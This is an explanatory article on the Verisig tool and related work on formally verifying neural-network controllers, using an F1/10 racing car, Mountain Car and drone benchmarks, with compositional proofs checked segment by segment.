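# The Verisig work of James Weimer and colleagues and the compositional verification of neural-network controllers

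## The problem, the papers and their authors

Verisig is a software tool for proving that a machine controlled by a neural network stays safe. Radoslav Ivanov, James Weimer and three colleagues built it at the University of Pennsylvania, and most of the same people later tried it on a small autonomous racing car. The goal was to prove that the car never touches a wall, whatever its starting position in a given stretch of hallway. Test drives can't prove this, because each covers only one starting position and even a stretch twenty centimetres wide contains infinitely many.

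The *controller* is the program that turns sensor readings into commands such as a steering angle. Here it is a neural network, a function whose many numerical weights come from training. The *plant* is the physical system being controlled, here the car, together with the equations that describe its motion. The *closed-loop system* is the controller and the plant together, each acting on the other over time.

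### Why checking the network alone is not enough

Much of the earlier work on verifying neural networks dealt with the network in isolation. Write $y$ for the sensor readings, $h$ for the network and $u$ for the command it produces. The task is then to show that whenever the readings satisfy some condition $\xi$, the command satisfies some condition $\psi$:

$$(\xi(y) \wedge h(y) = u) \Rightarrow \psi(u)$$

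An example is "if the wall ahead is less than a metre away, the network steers at least ten degrees to the right". Such checks are useful because a slight change in a network's input can change its output drastically. But whether a steering angle is safe depends on where the car is. Steering ten degrees to the right may take the car round a corner, but doing so half a metre earlier may put it into the inside wall. Each command also moves the car, which changes the next reading and so the next command. Safety therefore depends on the whole sequence of readings, commands and movements, and Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues point out in *Verisig 2.0* that it is unclear in general which condition on the network would guarantee it.

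There is also a technical obstacle. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018) explain in *Verisig* that the solvers behind most network-only checks handle linear constraints, on networks whose functions consist of straight pieces. A car's motion, however, involves sines, cosines and tangents. One could train a second network to imitate the car and give both networks to the solver, but the result would apply to the imitation, and it is not clear how to carry it over to the car.

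The closed-loop problem puts the condition on the plant instead. Let $X_0$ be the set of starting states and $x(t)$ the state at time $t$. The claim to prove is

$$x(0) \in X_0 \Rightarrow \psi(x(t)) \quad \text{for all } t \ge 0$$

where $\psi$ now concerns the car's distance from the walls. In practice the proofs often cover a limited time. When Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, applied Verisig to the racing car, the claim covered seven seconds, enough for one right turn and about half of the next hallway.

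The researchers state such a claim precisely by describing the system as a *hybrid automaton* (or hybrid system), a model with a finite set of *modes*, differential equations within each mode, and rules for jumping between modes. Each rule has a guard, which is the condition that permits the jump, and a reset, which can change the values of the variables during the jump. A thermostat is the usual simple example, with one equation for the temperature while the heating is on and another while it is off. The racing car moves smoothly, but its model needs modes because the formula for the distance measured by a laser beam changes when the beam slides off the end of one wall and lands on another.

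### How the error grows

The direct way to prove the claim is to compute the *reachable set*, all the states the system can get into from the given starting states, and check that none of them is too close to a wall. No algorithm can do this exactly for hybrid automata in general, so tools compute an *overapproximation*, a set that contains the true reachable set and is usually larger. If this larger set stays clear of the walls, so does the car in the model. If it touches a wall, the result is inconclusive, because the car may be unsafe or the computed set may be too big.

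A toy case shows how the computed set gets too big. Suppose a machine's state is a point on a sheet of paper, and every step turns all points by 45 degrees about the centre. The initial states form an upright square one centimetre across, centred on the page. The true reachable set never grows, because each step only turns the square. But suppose the tool can store only upright boxes. After one step the square stands on its corner, and the smallest upright box around it is 1.41 cm across. The next step turns that whole box, including the corners that no real state occupies, and the new box around it is 2 cm across. Every step multiplies the width by $\sqrt{2}$, so the computed set is 32 cm across after ten steps and over ten metres across after twenty.

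A gentler turn only delays this. At 5 degrees a step, the factor is $\cos 5° + \sin 5° \approx 1.083$, which makes the box about 270 times too wide after seventy steps, the number of steering commands in a seven-second run of the racing car. Researchers call this the wrapping effect. Real tools use better shapes than boxes. Verisig uses Taylor models, which are polynomials with an interval that bounds their error. This slows the growth, but Ivanov and colleagues still say that long tasks are hard to verify because error builds up quickly.

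If the computed set reaches a wall, the proof fails, even if the car itself would never have come near the wall. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) report this difficulty in all of their test problems in *Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural Network Controllers*. When the set of starting states was too large, the uncertainty could grow until even a true safety property could not be proved. They therefore split the starting set into small pieces and verified each one separately. This improves precision but takes more computing time, and the error in each piece still grows with the length of the task. The problem is not limited to the Pennsylvania tools. *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes*, a 2022 paper on a different method, reports that when a tool uses one kind of set for the plant and another for the network,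 converting between them adds error in every control cycle, and the result soon becomes useless.

Safety can also be proved without following the car through time, by finding an *invariant*, a region that the system never leaves once it is inside. If the region contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones, a proof about a single step shows that the system is safe for all time. Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, note that finding such a region can be intractable when the system has many state variables and the network many weights. Their method combines the two approaches, following the car through one track segment at a time and using invariants only where segments join. In 2024, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer still described proving safety over unlimited time as a significant challenge in *Provably Safe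 Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*.

### The racing car and its equations

The F1/10 is a one-tenth-scale car built for an autonomous racing competition. It can reach 40 miles per hour, but for the proofs the researchers kept it much slower, with a constant throttle and a speed limit of about 2.4 metres per second. The network controlled only the steering. It issues a new steering angle ten times a second, so at that limit the car travels about 24 cm between commands.

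Four numbers make up the car's state: its position $(x, y)$, its heading $\theta$ and its speed $v$. The equations come from the *bicycle model*, a standard simplification that merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one. With $u$ for the throttle and $\delta$ for the steering angle, they read:

$$\dot{x} = v\cos\theta, \qquad \dot{y} = v\sin\theta$$

$$\dot{v} = -c_a v + c_a c_m (u - c_h), \qquad \dot{\theta} = \frac{v}{\ell}\tan\delta$$

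A dot means rate of change. The first two equations describe the car's movement in the direction it is facing. In the third, the speed approaches a fixed value. Fitting the model to the car gave an acceleration constant $c_a = 1.633$, a motor constant $c_m = 0.2$ and a hysteresis constant $c_h = 4$. With the throttle at $u = 16$, the speed settles at $0.2 \times (16 - 4) = 2.4$ metres per second, the top speed just mentioned. The last equation describes how the car turns, which is faster at higher speed and with sharper steering, and slower for a longer car (here $\ell = 0.45$ m). In the 2019 study, the car can steer up to 15 degrees either way. At top speed and the sharpest steering angle, the heading changes by about 82 degrees a second, so a right-angle corner takes a little over one second.

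These equations omit the full bicycle model's *slip angle*, the angle between the direction the car points and the direction it travels. The formula for the slip angle contains an inverse tangent, which most verification tools for hybrid automata do not support, so Ivanov and colleagues set the angle to zero. They argue that it is small at low speed, and they saw no significant loss in the model's predictions. The simplification is fine on a straight. When the wheels are fully turned, however, their formula gives a slip angle of about 7.6 degrees, so the simplification is least accurate in turns, where the car is also most likely to hit something.

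The controller never receives the four state variables. Its only input is LiDAR, a sensor that sends out laser rays and measures how far each one travels before it meets an obstacle. A full scan has 1,081 rays, a quarter of a degree apart, from 135 degrees on one side of the heading to 135 degrees on the other. The model caps the range at 5 metres, since the researchers found their unit unreliable beyond that. If the nearest point of a wall is at distance $d$, and a ray leaves the car at an angle $\varphi$ from the direction of that point, the reading is

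$$\frac{d}{\cos\varphi}$$

This simple formula causes much of the trouble. If the car is in the middle of a hallway 1.5 metres wide, $d = 0.75$ m. For a ray that points straight at the wall, an error of one degree in the heading changes the reading by about a tenth of a millimetre. For a ray at 80 degrees, almost parallel to the wall, the same error can change it by 47 centimetres. A small uncertainty about the heading can therefore make the network's input very uncertain. Near a corner, up to four walls can be in range, each with its own version of the formula. When the computed set is wide enough for a ray to hit either of two walls, the tool has to follow both cases separately.

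The papers also differ over what counts as safe. In the 2019 study the car must never come within 0.3 metres of a wall. Ivanov and colleagues, in the 2021 compositional paper, treat the car as a square and require, for every point $(w_x, w_y)$ on a wall,

$$\max(|x - w_x|,\ |y - w_y|) \ge 0.15 \text{ m}$$

The 2021 condition keeps the walls out of a square 30 cm wide around the car's position. The car's front is 22.5 cm from its centre of mass, however, so the nose can stick out of the square by about 7 cm. Read strictly, the condition therefore does not guarantee that the whole car stays clear of the wall. The 0.3-metre margin leaves room for the nose.

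### Who wrote which paper

All five papers come from the University of Pennsylvania. Ivanov is the first author of each, so the citation "Ivanov et al." does not name the coauthors.

Ivanov, Weimer, Rajeev Alur, George Pappas and Insup Lee wrote the original Verisig paper, which circulated in 2018 and appeared in 2019 at the conference Hybrid Systems: Computation and Control. They tested Verisig on two problems, a simulated car too weak to drive straight up a hill and a four-rotor drone. Taylor Carpenter joined the same five for the next three papers. Their racing-car study appeared at the same conference in 2020. A journal version followed that December in *ACM Transactions on Embedded Computing Systems*, with a faster way of carrying sets of states through the network. Verisig 2.0, which adds techniques against the wrapping effect, appeared in 2021 at the Computer Aided Verification conference.

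The compositional paper was presented in 2021 at EMSOFT, the International Conference on Embedded Software. Ivanov and Kishor Jothimurugan, who contributed equally, wrote it with Steve Hsu, Shaan Vaidya, Alur and Osbert Bastani. The idea of training and verifying a controller segment by segment is theirs, and Weimer, Pappas and Lee were not co-authors. The paper is easy to credit to the whole group because Ivanov and Alur worked on both lines of research, the proofs run on Verisig, the car model comes from the racing-car study, and the paper shares a defence research contract and a naval research award with Verisig 2.0. Weimer contributed indirectly, through the tool and the model.

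Weimer has since left the University of Pennsylvania and is now an assistant professor of computer science at Vanderbilt University, with a secondary appointment in biomedical engineering, according to the university's page *James Weimer*. On a personal homepage at Vanderbilt, Weimer describes the research as aiming for safety guarantees and predictable performance in physical systems with learned components, mainly networked medical devices and autonomous vehicles.

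That is a research programme. The position on when such systems should go into use is in the joint papers and belongs to all their authors. The 2018 paper cites crashes of Tesla and Uber vehicles under automated driving as a reason to verify systems that contain neural networks. In the racing-car study, Ivanov and colleagues write that the unpredictable failures of neural networks underscore the need to assure safety before anyone deploys such systems "at scale". In the Verisig 2.0 paper, Ivanov and colleagues call for formal analysis and assurance before deployment, without limiting this to deployment at scale.

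## How Verisig turns a neural network into a system that can be checked

Good verification tools for hybrid automata existed before Verisig, but they work on differential equations, modes and jumps, and a neural network is a formula with none of these. Verisig rewrites the network as a hybrid automaton so that one existing tool can process the controller and the plant together.

### From a neuron to a differential equation

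Each neuron forms a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the *bias*) and puts the result $x$ through an activation function. In the networks that Verisig accepts, this function is the sigmoid

$$\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1, or its close relative tanh, which climbs from −1 to 1. The slope of the sigmoid depends only on its height: $\sigma'(x) = \sigma(x)(1-\sigma(x))$. Ivanov and colleagues built the 2018 version of Verisig on this fact. Hold $x$ fixed, introduce an artificial time $t$, and let $g(t) = \sigma(tx)$. By the chain rule,

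$$g'(t) = x\,g(t)\,(1-g(t)), \qquad g(0) = \sigma(0) = 0.5$$

Solving this equation from a starting value of 0.5 to $t = 1$ gives $g(1) = \sigma(x)$, the neuron's output, without computing an exponential. If $x$ ranges over an interval, the reachable set at $t = 1$ contains every output the neuron can produce. For tanh the equation is $g' = x(1-g^2)$, starting from 0.

### From layers to modes

The neurons in one layer can all run at once, but the next layer needs their final values, so each hidden layer gets its own mode. With $N$ neurons per layer, the automaton has $N$ values of $g$, which change during a mode, and $N$ weighted sums $x$, which stay fixed, plus a clock and an output variable. When the clock reaches 1, the automaton jumps to the next mode. The reset computes the next layer's weighted sums from the current values of $g$, then sets every $g$ back to 0.5 and the clock back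 to 0. An initial mode, which takes no time, loads the inputs, and a final mode holds the output, which is usually a plain weighted sum. A network of $L$ layers, counting the output layer, thus becomes an automaton with $L+1$ modes.

The 2018 paper illustrates this with a network of two hidden neurons:

$$u = 3\,\sigma(0.3y_1 + 0.2y_2 + 0.1) + 5\,\sigma(0.1y_1 + 0.5y_2 + 0.2)$$

It has two layers, so the automaton has three modes. Let $y_1$ lie in $[2,3]$ and $y_2$ in $[1,2]$. The first jump turns these inputs into weighted sums, between 0.9 and 1.4 for one neuron and between 0.9 and 1.5 for the other. The second mode runs both equations for one unit of time, and the last jump adds up the results. All the weights are positive and the sigmoid always rises, so the output is lowest when both inputs are lowest and highest when both are highest:

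$$3\sigma(0.9) + 5\sigma(0.9) \approx 5.69 \;\le\; u \;\le\; 3\sigma(1.4) + 5\sigma(1.5) \approx 6.49$$

The automaton's reachable set for $u$ is exactly this interval. A trained network has both positive and negative weights, and its minimum and maximum outputs can occur anywhere in the input set, so one needs a tool to bound them.

Verisig joins this automaton to the plant's to model the closed loop. Once every control period, a jump feeds the sensor readings into the network's first mode. The plant's variables and the physical clock stay constant while the network modes run. Another jump then sends the network's command to the plant, which runs under it until the next period. The model therefore treats the network's computation as instantaneous, although Ivanov and colleagues note in the 2020 journal article that one could add a delay. Verisig passes the combined automaton to Flow*, a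 reachability tool that other researchers published in 2013. The translation is exact, so all the overapproximation comes from Flow*.

### What an algorithm could decide in principle

Flow* can fail to reach a conclusion. The 2018 paper examines whether some other algorithm could always reach one, considering only the network and not the plant. A problem is *decidable* if some algorithm always finishes with a correct yes or no. Alfred Tarski found such an algorithm for statements about real numbers that use only addition, multiplication and comparison. Statements about sigmoid networks fall outside this class because the sigmoid contains an exponential.

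For a network with one hidden layer, Ivanov and colleagues can remove the exponentials. They assume that each input lies in an interval and that the hidden layer's weights are rational numbers, and they let $d$ be the product of the weights' denominators. They then replace each input $y$ with $z = e^{-y/d}$, which turns a term $e^{-wy}$ into $z^{wd}$. Since $wd$ is a whole number, only ordinary powers remain. By the theorem, verification is decidable if Tarski's algorithm accepts the condition on the output and if $e^{b}$, $e^{\alpha/d}$ and $e^{\beta/d}$ are rational for every bias $b$ and every input interval $[\alpha, \beta]$.

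Ivanov and colleagues call these requirements mild. The requirement on the interval ends is easy to meet, because one can widen each interval slightly. The requirement on the biases is harder to meet. A computer stores a bias as a rational number, and $e$ raised to a nonzero rational power is never rational, so a trained network will almost never satisfy it. One can change the network's parameters by arbitrarily small amounts until it does, but the theorem then covers the altered network rather than the original.

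With more hidden layers the substitution fails, because the first layer's sigmoids end up inside the second layer's exponentials. If all the parameters are rational, the problem is still decidable provided Schanuel's conjecture is true. The conjecture concerns the algebraic relations that can hold between numbers and their exponentials, and it was unproved when Weimer and colleagues wrote. Without it they get a weaker result, *δ-decidability*, which means the problem becomes decidable if every constraint is relaxed by a small amount δ. These theorems have limited practical value because Flow* does not use them and they do not cover the plant.

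### A car on a hill and a drone

The first test was Mountain Car, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning. The car's engine is too weak to climb the hill on the right, so the car must first back up the hill on the left to gain momentum. Its position $p$ and velocity $v$ change in steps:

$$p_{k+1} = p_k + v_k, \qquad v_{k+1} = v_k + 0.0015\,u_k - 0.0025\cos(3p_k)$$

The car starts at rest, somewhere between −0.6 and −0.4. It earns 100 points at the goal and loses $0.1u_k^2$ at every step, which penalises heavy use of the engine. By the usual standard, a controller has solved the task if it averages at least 90 points over 100 runs. Ivanov and colleagues wanted to prove that a controller would score at least 90 points from every starting position.

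Their network had two hidden layers of 16 neurons. They cut the starting range into 13 pieces and proved the claim for 12 of them, which cover −0.59 to −0.40, or 95 per cent of the range. Each piece took between 8 and 24 minutes. The proof failed on the piece from −0.60 to −0.59. Overapproximation alone could have caused this failure, but a simulation from −0.6 ended with a reward of 88, so the claim is false there. An average over 100 random runs would easily hide such a small shortfall. The researchers suspect that few training runs had started from that end of the range, and suggest retraining with more runs that do.

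In the second test, a four-rotor drone had to follow a planned path between obstacles. Its network chose among eight actions, which combined two settings each for pitch, roll and thrust. The starting positions formed a square 10 cm across, which the researchers divided into 16 smaller squares. For all 16, Verisig proved that the drone stays within 0.32 m of the plan in every coordinate during 30 control steps, which is enough to avoid the obstacles. The runs took between 11 and 59 minutes. This problem was harder than Mountain Car because the network switches abruptly between actions. Whenever the computed set was wide enough to allow two actions, Verisig had to follow both, and the number of branches can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

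Ivanov and colleagues also tested Verisig on neural networks alone, without a plant, against an older approach that replaces each sigmoid with about 100 straight-line segments and gives the result to an optimisation solver. The older approach was faster on small networks and on those with few layers, but its running time grew exponentially with the number of layers, while Verisig's grew linearly because each extra layer adds only one more mode of the same kind.

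### Taylor models instead of integration

The 2018 method wastes a lot of work. Flow* has to follow every neuron's equation from $t = 0$ to $t = 1$, although only the value at the end matters. In the 2020 article, Ivanov and colleagues skip the equation and approximate the sigmoid directly with a *Taylor model*. A Taylor model of a function $f$ on a domain $D$ is a polynomial $p$ together with an interval $I$, the *remainder*, such that

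$$f(x) \in p(x) + I \quad \text{for all } x \in D$$

The line $0.5 + x/4$ approximates the sigmoid on $[-0.1, 0.1]$ with an error of at most about 0.00002. On $[-1, 1]$, which is ten times as wide, the error is up to 0.019, about 900 times as large. This is one reason small verification instances work so much better than large ones.

Taylor models improve on plain intervals because the polynomial records how quantities depend on each other. Suppose two neurons both compute $\sigma(x)$ for the same $x$ in $[-0.1, 0.1]$, and the next layer subtracts one output from the other. The true difference is 0. With intervals, each output lies between 0.475 and 0.525, so the difference could be anything from −0.05 to 0.05. With Taylor models, the two polynomials cancel and leave only the remainders, which total at most 0.00004 in either direction.

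Verisig propagates Taylor models through the network one layer at a time. It computes the weighted sums as polynomials and finds an interval that contains each sum. It then expands the sigmoid around the middle of that interval, bounds the error with Taylor's theorem, and substitutes the polynomial for the sum into the expansion. Flow* already uses Taylor models for the plant, so Verisig can pass them between controller and plant without conversion.

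On Mountain Car, most instances now took about half a minute instead of more than ten minutes. In a cruise-control problem, one car follows another, the front car brakes suddenly, and for the next five seconds the gap must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 seconds. The time per instance fell from over 9 hours to about 25 minutes, so the whole proof, with 20 instances, took about 8 hours of computing instead of more than a week. The saving was smaller for the drone because more of its computing time goes on the plant.

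In the cruise-control problem, uncertainty about speed also inflates the computed sets much more than uncertainty about position does. Dividing the starting set more finely by speed would therefore make sense, though the researchers had divided it evenly by the lead car's position.

### Preconditioning and shrink wrapping

Taylor models still accumulate error, because the remainder grows with each layer and each step. Verisig 2.0, which Ivanov and colleagues presented in 2021, adapts two techniques from the study of differential equations to slow this growth.

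*Preconditioning* chooses better axes for the box that the tool puts around the polynomial's values when it updates the remainder. An upright box fits badly around a tilted set. In the toy case of the turning square, an upright box around the tilted square is 1.41 cm wide, while a box with the same tilt fits exactly. Verisig 2.0 finds a suitable tilt from the linear terms of the Taylor models, which usually matter most. It writes their matrix $M$ as a product $QR$, where $Q$ has perpendicular columns of length one and $R$ is upper triangular. It then does the sigmoid calculation on $Q$ alone, where the box fits well, and substitutes the rest back in.

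*Shrink wrapping* deals with a remainder that has already become large. For example, a variable might equal $0.5 + 0.02s$ with a remainder of ±0.001, where $s$ runs from −1 to 1. The tool can replace this with $0.5 + 0.021s$ and no remainder. The range is still 0.479 to 0.521, but all the uncertainty is now in the polynomial, where later steps can track and cancel it. With several variables, however, the new model is a box and loses the relations between them, so Verisig 2.0 does this only when the remainder is larger than one millionth and also larger than 1 per cent of the total range.

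Verisig 2.0 also computes the neurons of a layer in parallel. Ivanov and colleagues tested it on 17 cases from 10 benchmark problems, some of which had more than one network. It proved 16 of the cases, while the previous version proved 11. They report speed-ups of up to 21 times over the previous version and up to 268 times over ReachNN*, a tool that fits polynomials to sampled outputs of the network.

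Both figures are for the best case, with Verisig 2.0 running on 40 processor cores. The previous Verisig can't run in parallel, and on a single core the factor of 21 drops to about 5. The single-core factor is still about 160 against ReachNN*, which used a graphics processor. ReachNN* was faster than Verisig 2.0 on one benchmark, at 31 seconds against 51, and the previous Verisig was faster on the smallest Mountain Car network.

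### Limits and rivals

Verisig needs activation functions with derivatives, which rules out ReLU, the function $\max(0, x)$. Its graph has a corner at zero, where Taylor's theorem does not apply. This is a serious restriction, since the 2020 article calls ReLU arguably the most common activation function. Users also have to split the starting set by hand, and the article leaves automatic splitting to future work. Verisig also could not handle controllers that work from camera images.

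Rival tools avoid some of these limits. *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) sorts the tools into two groups. One group computes only the range of commands the network can give and passes that range to a separate tool for the plant. This loses the link between a state and its command. If the network steers right near the left wall and left near the right wall, the plant tool must also consider a car near the left wall that steers left. The other group keeps the command as a function of the starting state, which is usually more accurate but takes more computation.

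| Tool | Sets it computes with | Activation functions | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verisig 2.0 | Taylor models | differentiable only | function |
| POLAR-Express | Taylor models | any continuous, including ReLU | function |
| JuliaReach | zonotopes (symmetric, flat-sided shapes) and Taylor models | any continuous | range |
| CORA | polynomial zonotopes (a curved version) | any continuous | range |
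| NNV | star sets (shapes defined by linear constraints) | ReLU, sigmoid, tanh | range |

On the cruise-control problem in the 2020 article, NNV's sets were two to three times as large as Verisig's by the end, but Verisig took 50 to 100 per cent longer. Wang and colleagues report that POLAR-Express, the tool most similar to Verisig 2.0, was the fastest and most precise of the seven they tested. In each comparison, the developers of one of the tools chose the problems and settings.

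ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition, is a more neutral source. Verisig took part in 2019 and again in 2021, when Weimer co-wrote the joint report. Johnson, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *ARCH-COMP21 Category Report*, declined to rank the tools, partly because each team had used its own computer. The organisers now run every tool on the same machine. In the latest edition, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe four tools (CORA, JuliaReach, CROWN-Reach and immrax) on 12 benchmarks. Verisig, NNV and POLAR-Express did not take part, though CROWN-Reach uses Flow*'s library for the plant.

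These tools are far faster than Verisig was in 2020. On the 2026 cruise control problem, CORA and CROWN-Reach each needed about 3 seconds and JuliaReach half a second. Verisig took about 8 hours on a version with a shallower network and a narrower range of starting speeds, though the computers differed.

The fourth tool, immrax, needed only 0.12 seconds, but it solved a different problem, in which the network updates its command continuously rather than at the fixed intervals the benchmark specifies. Because of this difference, immrax found a violation on a pendulum benchmark where the other three tools proved the controller correct.

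How a controller is trained can matter as much for verification as the choice of tool. One benchmark has two controllers for the same robot, which must avoid an obstacle and reach a goal. The first was trained in the ordinary way, and the second was trained using whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA verified the first in 412 seconds and the second in 2.3 seconds, while JuliaReach could verify only the second.

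Large networks and long runs are still hard to verify. No network in the 2026 competition has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, and none takes more than 12 inputs, whereas the racing car's controller takes 21 laser readings. The list of solved problems has hardly changed since 2025. In one of the hardest, a cart has to balance a pole for ten seconds, with a new command every 0.02 seconds, or 500 in all. Only CORA produced a proof, after its developers had cut each starting range to 40 per cent of its width. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the frequent commands cause the difficulty, because every exchange between network and plant can enlarge the computed set.

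## The compositional method: proving each segment and each join

Splitting the starting set is not enough for a long drive, so Ivanov and colleagues also split the drive in their 2021 compositional paper. They build tracks from five kinds of segment: straights, and right and left turns of 90 and 120 degrees. Each kind is one mode of a hybrid automaton. They prove that the car gets safely through each kind of segment and always leaves it in a state covered by the proof for the next one. The result covers tracks of any length made of these segments in any order.

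### An idea from program verification

The argument comes from Hoare logic, a method for proving programs correct that Tony Hoare published in 1969. Its basic statement is $\{P\}\,S\,\{Q\}$, which means that if the condition $P$ holds before the program $S$ runs, the condition $Q$ holds afterwards. Two such statements combine if the condition in the middle matches:

$$\{P\}\,S_1\,\{R\} \ \text{ and } \ \{R\}\,S_2\,\{Q\} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \{P\}\,S_1;S_2\,\{Q\}$$

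If a program $S$ leaves its starting condition $P$ true, written $\{P\}\,S\,\{P\}$, then $P$ will still hold after any number of runs.

For the car, $S$ is the drive through one segment, $P$ is the *pre-region*, the set of states in which the car must enter the segment, and $Q$ is the *post-region*, the set in which it must leave. The computed set may grow during a turn, but the proof for that turn succeeds if the set still fits inside the post-region at the end. The next proof starts from a pre-region of fixed size, so the error does not build up from one segment to the next. This requires the controller to bring the car back into a small region at the end of every segment, with some room left for the overapproximation.

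### The four conditions

A state $s$ consists of the car's position, heading, speed and current mode. The two regions of mode $q$ are $\mathrm{Pre}_q$ and $\mathrm{Post}_q$, and $\mathrm{Safe}$ is the set of states in which the car is clear of the walls. $\mathrm{Exit}$ is the set of states that trigger a mode change as soon as the car reaches them.

The *start condition* is that every starting state lies in some pre-region:

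$$X_0 \subseteq \bigcup_q \mathrm{Pre}_q$$

The *exit condition* is that every state in a post-region triggers a mode change:

$$\bigcup_q \mathrm{Post}_q \subseteq \mathrm{Exit}$$

The *segment condition* is that from every state in a pre-region, the car safely reaches the post-region of the same mode. If $s(t)$ is its state after driving for a time $t$ from $s(0) \in \mathrm{Pre}_q$, there must be some $t > 0$ such that

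$$s(t) \in \mathrm{Post}_q, \qquad s(t') \in \mathrm{Safe} \ \text{ for } 0 \le t' \le t, \qquad s(t') \notin \mathrm{Exit} \ \text{ for } 0 \le t' < t$$

The last part rules out a car that crosses the end of the segment outside the post-region, for example too close to a wall.

The *join condition* is that every mode change from a post-region lands in a pre-region. With $s \to s'$ for a possible mode change,

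$$s \in \mathrm{Post}_q \ \text{ and } \ s \to s' \quad\Rightarrow\quad s' \in \mathrm{Pre}_{q'} \ \text{ for some } q'$$

Any kind of segment can follow any other, so with five kinds there are 25 joins to check.

Ivanov and colleagues choose regions that satisfy the start and exit conditions, so only the segment and join conditions remain to be verified. Verisig checks the segment condition. It can prove only that something bad never happens, so the researchers set a time limit and define the bad event as the car not reaching the post-region by then. Checking the join condition requires only linear programming, a fast, standard optimisation method.

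### Why the conditions are enough

Theorem 3.9 of the paper establishes that the controller is *safe* and *live* if all four conditions hold. Safe means the car never leaves $\mathrm{Safe}$. Live means the mode changes infinitely often, so the car keeps completing segments. Safety alone would be a weak guarantee, because a parked car is also safe.

The proof of liveness is by contradiction. Suppose the car makes only finitely many mode changes from post-regions. Take its state just after the last of them, or its starting state if there were none. This state lies in a pre-region, by the join condition if there was a mode change and by the start condition if there wasn't. By the segment condition, the car then reaches a post-region, and by the exit condition it changes mode there. The car therefore makes at least one more such mode change than supposed, which is a contradiction.

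The safety proof divides the drive into stretches between mode changes. The car begins each stretch in a pre-region. By the segment condition, it stays safe until it reaches the post-region, and no other mode change can happen on the way. Every stretch is therefore safe, so the whole drive is safe.

Both steps assume that there is no *Zeno* behaviour, meaning infinitely many mode changes in a finite time. If the modes changed after one second, then after another half second, then a quarter, and so on, all the changes would happen within two seconds, and the proof wouldn't cover anything after that. The racing car can't behave like this because it has to drive through a whole segment between changes, and its speed is limited. In the 90-degree right turn, for instance, the published pre- and post-regions are about 9 metres apart in a straight line, which takes at least 3.7 seconds to cover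 at 2.4 metres per second.

### One join in numbers

The regions are boxes, with one interval for each state variable. At the start of a segment, $x$ is the distance from the left wall and $y$ the distance from the start, both in metres. The heading $\theta$ is in radians, and $\pi/2$ means straight ahead. At the end of a right turn, the car faces along the $x$-axis, so its heading is close to 0.

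A mode change does not move the car. It only switches to the coordinates of the next segment. Ivanov and colleagues publish the boxes but not the formula for this switch. For the right turn, the boxes imply

$$x_{\text{new}} = 6.5 - y, \qquad y_{\text{new}} = x - 8, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \frac{\pi}{2}$$

| | Post-region of the right turn | The same box in new coordinates |
|---|---|---|
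| Across the corridor | $y$ from 5.67 to 5.75 | $x$ from 0.75 to 0.83 |
| Along the corridor | $x$ from 8 to 8.24 | $y$ from 0 to 0.24 |
| Heading | −0.0042 to 0.002 | $\pi/2 - 0.0042$ to $\pi/2 + 0.002$ |
| Speed (m/s) | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The right-hand column is exactly the published pre-region, which is the same for all five modes, so the join condition holds for a right turn followed by any mode. A computer can check this using only the corners of the box, because the change of coordinates keeps straight lines straight. If the corners land inside the pre-region, so does everything between them.

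The pre-region is a very small box. The safety condition allows the car to be anywhere in the middle 1.2 metres of the 1.5-metre-wide corridor, but the pre-region allows only the 8 centimetres just right of the centre line. The heading may vary by about a third of a degree in total. The speed must be exactly 2.4 metres per second. Under the car's equations, a car that starts slower approaches this speed but never reaches it, so the pre-region as published excludes a car that starts from rest.

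The 24 centimetres along the corridor come from the controller's timing. In the theorem, the mode changes the instant the car crosses the line, but the real controller reacts only at its next command, when the car may be 24 centimetres past it. For the final proofs, the researchers used slightly larger boxes to leave room for overapproximation. They cut the starting box for each turn into 1,000 5-millimetre squares, enough to cover 10 by 25 centimetres.

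The formula also gives the shape of the turn. The wall ahead is 6.5 metres from the start of the segment, and the inside corner is 5 metres from the start. The LiDAR's range is also 5 metres, so the corner is just out of range when the car enters the segment. The model computes each laser reading from the current segment alone. If the LiDAR could detect the next corner before the car finished the current segment, the readings would depend on the next segment as well, and one could no longer verify the segments separately.

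### Training the controllers and recognising the segment

The same distance creates a problem for the controller, because a turn at first looks just like a straight segment. The car has no map and must work out from its laser readings which kind of segment it is in.

Ivanov and colleagues first train two steering networks for right turns, one for turns of 90 degrees and the other for turns of 120. They use reinforcement learning, in which a network tries out actions in simulation and adjusts its weights to earn more reward. Left turns use the same networks with the readings mirrored and the steering reversed, and straights use the 90-degree network. Each training run starts at a random point in the pre-region. The network earns 5 points for every safe step and a large penalty for a crash. It also loses points for straying from the middle of the corridor before and after the turn, so that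 the segments fit together.

A *mode predictor* then chooses which steering network to use. It consists of six more networks. One of them, $\mu_{\text{new}}$, names the kind of segment the car is entering. The other five are *exit detectors*, one for each mode, and each outputs 1 when the car seems to have left its mode and 0 otherwise. If $o_k$ is the laser scan at step $k$ and $q_k$ the predicted mode, the rule is

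$$q_k = \begin{cases} q_{k-1} & \text{if } \mu_{q_{k-1}}(o_k) = 0 \\ \mu_{\text{new}}(o_k) & \text{if } \mu_{q_{k-1}}(o_k) = 1 \end{cases}$$

The researchers train these networks on labelled scans. Each exit detector learns to output 0 on scans from its own kind of segment and 1 on scans from the first 50 centimetres of the other kinds. This lets the predictor recover from mistakes. If $\mu_{\text{new}}$ wrongly outputs "straight" in a sharp turn, the exit detector for straights should output 1 on a later scan, and $\mu_{\text{new}}$ then runs again. In simulation, the predictor was sometimes wrong far from a turn, but it switched to the right mode in time. Some mistakes, such as classifying a 90-degree right turn as a straight, make no difference because the car uses the same steering network for both.

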